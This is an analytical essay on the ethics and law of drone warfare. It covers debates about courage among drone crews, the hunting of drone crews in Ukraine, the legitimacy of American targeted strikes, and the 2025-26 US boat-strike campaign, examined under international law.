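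Jeangène Vilmer doubts that drones raise a new problem. When Archidamus, a king of Sparta, first saw a catapult in about 370 BC, he lamented that this was the end of man's valour. The chevalier de Bayard ordered captured crossbowmen executed as cowards. In 1901 a British admiral called submarines "unfair, underhand, and damned un-British". Jeangène Vilmer also quotes the lawyer Jens Ohlin, who writes that mutual risk has never been an essential part of the law of armed conflict. In the preface to Entraygues's collection *L'Âge du drone* (2017), Jeangène Vilmer calls it simplistic to describe drone warfare as riskless, pointing to the crews in theatre, the psychological danger and the chance that terrorists will attack operators at home.

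The history shows that soldiers have wrongly announced the end of courage before. It is less useful against Kahn, whose claim is moral and would hold even if no army had ever respected it. Sparrow also points out that drones differ from most older weapons. An enemy can shoot down a bomber or shell a gun, and commanders sometimes send their crews on missions that may kill them, but no mission is dangerous for the operator of a long-range drone. The French army is still worried too, and a paper on the limits of remote war published by the Ministère des Armées warns that a side that wins without sacrificing soldiers may be tempted into disproportionate destruction.

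### What courage a drone crew needs

Sparrow distinguishes physical courage, the capacity to face injury and death, from moral courage, the willingness to do what is right at a personal cost. He is answering the philosopher Jesse Kirkpatrick, who argued that critics of drones define courage too narrowly and overlook the risks that crews do run. Sparrow concedes that operators who know the work may damage them psychologically need courage to report for duty. He also grants that some show moral courage when they reluctantly kill a person they have watched for weeks, although others seem eager to fire. He thinks the clearest case is the operator who risks a career by refusing to fire on people who look like civilians.

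Sparrow still doubts that risking psychological harm amounts to martial courage, since medics and chaplains risk it too and the enemy does not inflict the operator's injury. He allows that deciding to kill may take a distinctively martial moral courage, because doctors and aid workers never have to make that decision. But if refusing to kill takes the most courage, then deserters and conscientious objectors may be the bravest, and it would be strange to call their courage martial.

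Sparrow also distinguishes a brave act from the virtue of courage, which people acquire through practice and among others who value it. This helps explain how drones could affect identity in the way Goffi fears. Drone crews get little practice in facing danger, and if the public concludes that the armed forces no longer want bravery, people who prize it may not enlist. Sparrow gives two reasons to regret this that Goffi does not. Soldiers who have faced death may understand things about war that technicians miss, and governments might start more wars if nobody had to be brave to fight them. But he admits that civilians living below might prefer a conscientious technician to a warrior with a less accurate weapon.

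Nicholas Brown, a Christian ethicist, applies to drone crews the word "valour", which the medal's opponents denied them. He does so in "Unmanned? The Bodily Harms and Moral Valor of Drone Warfare", his chapter in Custers's volume *The Future of Drone Use* (2016). Pairing valour with bodily harm is open to Sparrow's objection about medics, that suffering harm in the course of duty does not make someone a warrior. A case for valour would be stronger if it rested on what crews decide, including what they refuse to do.

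Goffi had already described this kind of courage. In "Expression libre", his essay on free thinking in Inflexions, he noted that the armed forces usually discuss courage in connection with physical violence. He borrowed the philosopher Michel Foucault's idea that telling someone a hurtful truth takes courage from both the speaker and the listener, who has to accept it. The speaker risks a career. So when Goffi told his interviewer that soldiers out of danger would no longer need courage, he can only have meant courage as warriors understand it.

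The same essay discusses Stanley Milgram's 1963 experiment, in which a scientist told people to give another person what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. Goffi reports that 65 per cent obeyed, but only 20.5 per cent when the scientist was not physically present. A drone crew could resemble either condition, because its commanders may be on another continent but can watch the same live video. Lieutenant-Colonel John Wheeler, writing in Entraygues's collection, warns that live video tempts headquarters to micromanage. Sparrow expects a drone operator to find it easier to refuse an order than a marine among comrades would, because the operator feels less terror and anger and weaker demands of loyalty. Even so, an operator who refuses while a general is watching needs the courage that Goffi wanted soldiers to have.

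### Drone crews in Ukraine

Goffi was thinking of wars in which a rich state flew large drones by satellite over people who could not strike back at the crews. Sparrow pointed out in 2015 that the crews' safety depended partly on the enemy. He wrote that a well-armed opponent would fire cruise missiles at the bases, and that operators and janitors alike would then need physical courage to come to work.

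Ifri (2025), the French institute of international relations, describes drones saturating the front lines in the war in Ukraine. It cites a Russian estimate that first-person-view drones, small aircraft whose pilots steer through an onboard camera, carried out 40 to 50 per cent of reconnaissance and combat missions. Most of these drones have a short range, and Jeangène Vilmer had pointed out before the full-scale invasion that a short range forces the crew onto the battlefield.

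In Ukraine, each side hunts the other's drone crews. A radio transmission can reveal an antenna's position, and a reconnaissance drone can follow a returning aircraft to the people who launched it. By 2025 Rubicon, a Russian drone formation, had made Ukrainian crews one of its main targets. A pilot in a cellar a few kilometres from the front has good reason to be afraid and, unlike the cook at Bagram, is in danger because of the job. Kahn's condition is met, since each side's crews can kill the other's. Sparrow's main reason for withholding the word "martial" also no longer applies.

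Goffi's claim that remote weapons drive out fear and courage therefore does not hold for drones in general. His account of sacrifice holds up better. He said that people accept death for something they value above their own lives, and that asking this of them makes most sense when another state threatens their country's survival. Ukrainians were fighting an invasion, so his reasoning suggests that the ideal of sacrifice would remain strong there, however many drones they flew.

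The technology still matters because a satellite link lets a government withdraw its crews from the battlefield entirely, which it cannot do with infantry. Any army whose pilots are being hunted has a strong motive to move them further back, but whether they are safe there depends on how far the enemy can shoot.

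## Whether the American drone strikes were legitimate

The people the United States attacked with drones in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia had no way of striking back at the crews. American forces also flew armed drones in the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, but targeted strikes away from those battlefields, many of them by the CIA, drew the most criticism. The first credibly reported strike of this kind was on 3 November 2002, when a missile hit a car in Yemen and killed six men, including an al-Qaeda leader suspected of organising the attack on the warship USS Cole. *Remotely Piloted Aircraft (Armed Drones) and Autonomous Weapons Systems* collects reports by Philip Alston and Christof Heyns, successive UN special rapporteurs on unlawful killings. Heyns put the number of strikes in Pakistan at about 300 by late 2011, and in 2014 cited a minimum estimate of 2,835 deaths in the three countries.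 Nobody outside the programme could establish how many of the dead were civilians. In 2010 Alston found estimates of civilian deaths in Pakistan alone that ranged from about 20, according to anonymous American officials, to many hundreds.

E-International Relations asked Goffi whether the American drone strikes were effective and whether they were ethical. He thought their effectiveness was hard to measure, because strikes may achieve their immediate aims without bringing a final goal any closer. He answered the ethical question separately for each side.

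### What each side can say

Goffi says that those who suffer the strikes can legitimately see something unethical in a weapon that gives its targets no chance to prepare for combat and exposes them to far more risk than its users. For those who use it, he says, the weapon is ethical because it protects American security and advances American interests. He adds that drones are no less ethical than roadside bombs or suicide attacks. He concludes that ethics cannot judge drones objectively, whereas international law can.

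Goffi's account of the victims' side leaves out many of the victims. *Human Rights and Human Realities* (Dvaladze, Jansen and Zwijnenburg, 2018) describes the case of Dhabia Ali Ahmed Al Taisi, a 63-year-old Yemeni woman who walked out of a house in Yakla one afternoon in December 2017. According to her family, an American drone fired on her, and shrapnel killed her pregnant niece as well. Her son wanted to know what the women had done. A fairer fight would not have addressed his complaint, because the women were not fighting anyone. American forces also accept that they may not target civilians, so if the family's account is right, an American officer has the same reason to condemn the strike.

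The American justification in the comparison is weak too. Any government can say that a killing served its security. If that were enough to make the killing ethical from the government's point of view, it could condemn only the strikes that failed to serve its security. Goffi might reply that he is describing how people justify violence, as a constructivist would, without endorsing either justification. But when two sides disagree about a killing, one of them can still be wrong, so describing their justifications doesn't show that ethics has no answer.

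The remark about roadside bombs and suicide attacks does little to settle whether the drone strikes were legitimate. Goffi holds that weapons are morally neutral, so what matters is whom people use them against and why. A roadside bomb under an army convoy and a suicide attack on a market may differ more from each other morally than either does from a drone strike.

### Can an obsolete law be the judge?

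Goffi defers to international law on whether the American drone strikes were legitimate, but at the start of the same interview he says that new actors, globalisation and new technology have slowly made international law obsolete. He calls the law of armed conflict the perfect illustration of this. When people cannot rely on legal norms, he says, they turn to moral ones. A few answers later, he says that ethics is too subjective to judge drones and that the law should judge them instead.

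One can partly reconcile the two claims. Goffi's 2013 article treats law as a fixed rule and moral philosophy as a guide to decisions. A speed limit from the age of horse-drawn carts would be a bad rule for motorways, but a court could still establish who had broken it. Similarly, an outdated law of war could provide a common standard for judging a strike afterwards, while ethics could help a minister or officer facing a case the law's drafters had not foreseen. "Objective" would then mean only that the standard stays the same whoever applies it.

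This works less well where the rule is unclear. Lawyers disagree about whether a war against an armed group extends to its members in other countries. To choose between the readings, they have to consider how much danger a state may impose on people who live near a suspect, which is partly a moral judgment.

Heyns would have rejected the premise that the law is obsolete. He held that existing rules could deal with drones and that states should not weaken them for a new weapon. The European Union also told the UN in 2013 that the legal framework was adequate. Goffi himself complains that the United States bypasses international law, which it would hardly need to do if the law were obsolete.

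### Secrecy, accountability and civilian crews

Goffi criticizes the Americans more harshly on politics than on ethics. He tells E-International Relations that the drone policy has cast suspicion on the morality of American foreign policy and damaged the country's image. He finds a flagrant gap between the values the United States often proclaims and its actions, and says the same of France, with its many interventions. He also accuses the United States of violating other states' sovereignty.

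Goffi counts it among drones' advantages that they are less visible than troops, but he thinks a government that acts out of sight feels less answerable to other countries and to its own citizens. In a democracy the people are supposed to have a say in foreign policy, and he thinks the use of drones sidelines them. These criticisms don't require an objective ethics, because one can condemn a government for betraying values it professes, or for hiding its actions from the voters who are meant to control it, without deciding whose values are right.

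Heyns made a similar complaint in 2013, when critics were objecting to the lack of an official record of the dead. Journalists did much of the counting. Dvaladze and colleagues cite the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's database, which in 2018 listed at least 4,737 American drone strikes since 2004 and up to 10,667 people killed, including up to 1,551 civilians.

It is therefore odd that Goffi calls drones "operated by civilians" valuable tools against terrorism. The obvious example was the CIA's fleet. According to Alston, civilians reportedly flew it from the agency's headquarters in Virginia, some of them intelligence officers and others private contractors, often retired from the military. Outsiders also knew less about this fleet than about any other part of the American programme. Heyns wanted governments to place drone operations in institutions that could disclose how they chose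 targets and what precautions they took, which an intelligence agency is poorly placed to do. If Goffi wanted both civilian crews and accountability, he needed to say who would oversee them.

### Does cheaper force mean more force?

In the 2013 article, Goffi reported the view that drones lower the threshold for the use of force by keeping soldiers safe. By the time of the interview he was sceptical of this view. He says a state that wants a war will wage it with whatever it has. Crossbows, muskets, tanks and fighter jets made fighting easier in their day, as special forces and private contractors do now, and he asks whether they made states more willing to fight. He believes that states decide on war by weighing costs and benefits, even if governments often calculate badly.

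But a weapon that puts fewer soldiers at risk would change that calculation. Suppose a president sees some benefit in killing a militant commander, but not enough to justify losing soldiers in a raid. If the president has an armed drone, the same benefit may be enough to justify a strike. Goffi is right about wars that a government would have fought even at the greater risk to its soldiers. The drone makes a difference when the benefit justifies using force only at the lower risk. His historical examples don't help him either, since muskets and special forces may also have made governments more willing to use force.

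The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci agrees that drones may make war easier but questions the usual explanation, that they reduce the attacker's casualties. In *Drones and the Threshold for Waging War* (2017), he argues that drones could both reduce those casualties and make war more likely without the first explaining the second. In a 2013 speech, Barack Obama defended drone strikes partly by arguing that sending troops would make Americans look like an occupying army and might trigger an international crisis. Drone operations are also harder for journalists to cover, and Di Nucci adds that they escape some of the procedures and laws that apply to other operations. Drones might even make force easier to use while increasing the attacker's losses, if they provoked terrorism at home, though Di Nucci offers no evidence that this has happened.

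Diplomatic trouble, bad publicity and a hostile parliament are all costs in Goffi's sense, and they can deter a government as effectively as the deaths of its soldiers. Goffi's complaint that drones keep the public out of the decision is therefore a reason to believe the claim he doubts, that drones lower the threshold for using force.

A lower threshold for using force isn't always bad. Di Nucci discusses Zack Beauchamp and Julian Savulescu, who argue that fear of casualties helped keep the United States out of Rwanda during the genocide, and that drones could make such rescues more likely. Di Nucci replies that one must also count the other uses of force that drones would encourage, many of which would not look like wars. Goffi was asked whether drones would drag the United States into conflicts. He could be right that they seldom start a war but still underestimate how many separate strikes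 they make possible.

Di Nucci's point about procedures is relevant to the campaign the US military began in September 2025 to destroy boats it accused of carrying drugs in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a president who sends forces into "hostilities" must withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress approves. As the deadline approached, the administration argued that it did not need approval because the strikes were not hostilities. *Trump administration says War Powers Resolution does not apply to boat strikes* (Fouda, 2025) quotes an official who supported this argument by saying that drones launched from distant ships carried out most of the strikes, so the people on the boats could not endanger Americans.

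The administration reportedly also told Congress that the country was in a formal armed conflict. FCNL (2026), a Quaker lobbying group, points out that the House committee behind the 1973 law chose "hostilities" because it was broader than "armed conflict" and could cover a confrontation before anyone had fired. On that reading, it makes little sense to say that a country is in an armed conflict but not in hostilities.

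This is good evidence that a government will cite its crews' safety to avoid a vote, but weaker evidence that drones caused the campaign, since the president could have ordered it with crewed aircraft. Obama made much the same argument about crews' safety in Libya in 2011, even though NATO fought that war largely with crewed jets.

### The legal test

Lawyers broadly agree that an armed drone is not in itself an illegal weapon. *Extraterritorial targeting by means of armed drones*, an article in the Red Cross's journal, first examines *jus ad bellum*, the law on when states may use force, and then whether there is an armed conflict and the rules on whom a force may target and where. Heyns insisted that a strike must comply with every body of law that applies to it.

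If a man plans bombings in one country while living in another, a state that wants to kill him needs the consent of the highest authorities where he lives. They may give it secretly, but they must give it in advance, and the strikes must stop if they withdraw it. Without consent, the state must show that it is defending itself against a grave armed attack that has occurred or is imminent, and it must report its actions to the UN Security Council.

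The state must also be in an armed conflict with the targeted man's group before it can rely on the law of armed conflict. For such a conflict to exist, the group must have a command structure and be able to plan operations, and the violence must go well beyond sporadic attacks. The state may then target him as someone whose continuing role is to fight, subject to the rule on proportionality. If there is no armed conflict, human rights law allows the state to kill him only when nothing less will stop an imminent threat to life. Alston concluded that targeted killing by drone outside armed conflict is almost never likely to be legal. The death of a bystander would then be unlawful too, however important the target.

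The American government claimed to be in a worldwide armed conflict with al-Qaeda. The International Committee of the Red Cross held that no such conflict existed and that lawyers had to classify each situation separately. Goffi says that people call the "war on terror" a war in error. His point was about strategy and propaganda, and "armed conflict" has a narrower meaning in law. But if his view also applies in law, the test he prefers would condemn many of the strikes far from the fighting in Afghanistan, a much harsher result than his verdict for each side suggests.

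In 2014, Heyns concluded that some strikes may have complied with the law of armed conflict, while others raised serious concerns. He thought strikes outside any armed conflict almost certainly violated human rights law. Outsiders could not tell which strikes belonged in which group without facts that the government kept secret.

### The boat strikes

The boat campaign is easier to judge because the legal case against it depends less on secret facts. Its first-year toll was at least 68 vessels and 223 deaths, according to *United States*, a statement by UN experts (Saul, Tidball-Binz and colleagues, 2026). The strikes resumed in August 2026 after a pause of some months, according to JURIST's *UN experts demand an end to unlawful killings by the US* (2026). Another strike killed six people on 30 November (Ceder, 2026, *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist*).

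Ben Saul, the UN special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, had already argued in March that smuggling drugs is not an armed attack, so the United States has no right of self-defence against it (Saul 2026, *Human rights situation in extraterritorial security operations*). An attack on a boat registered in no country doesn't violate another state's sovereignty, but the people on board still have a right to life. Saul finds no armed conflict either, because the gangs are not using military violence against the United States and lack the organisation of an armed force. The strikes must therefore be judged under human rights law. The administration had not claimed that anyone on the boats was about to kill somebody, and the secretary of state had indicated that American forces could have intercepted them. Deaths from drugs that Americans might later buy and take are too remote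 to count as an imminent threat.

The administration's legal case relies on treating the campaign as war. The Intercept (2025) reported that a classified Justice Department opinion treats the drugs as lawful military targets because they earn money for cartels that are supposedly fighting the United States. Officials said the department meant the opinion to shield personnel from prosecution. According to Just Security's *The OLC Maduro Memorandum*, a later memorandum goes further and counts civilians who assist in "war-sustaining activities" as taking a direct part in hostilities. Saul replies that direct participation requires a direct causal link to military harm. Without that limit, an enemy could target anyone whose work helps to fund an army.

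Saul has the better argument, because even if everyone on the boats were proven to be a smuggler, there would still be no armed attack or imminent threat. But special rapporteurs are independent experts whose findings don't bind a government as a court's judgment would. Alston had objected years earlier to the American position that each state may decide for itself whether the law of armed conflict governs a killing. If states may do that, the legal verdict depends on which side one takes, just as much as Goffi thought the ethical verdict did. The law can be objective in Goffi's sense only if someone other than the attacker applies it and can read the attacker's reasons. In June 2026, civil liberties groups were asking a federal court in New York to order the release of the opinion behind the boat strikes, according to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Court Hears Arguments on Releasing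 Memo* (2026).
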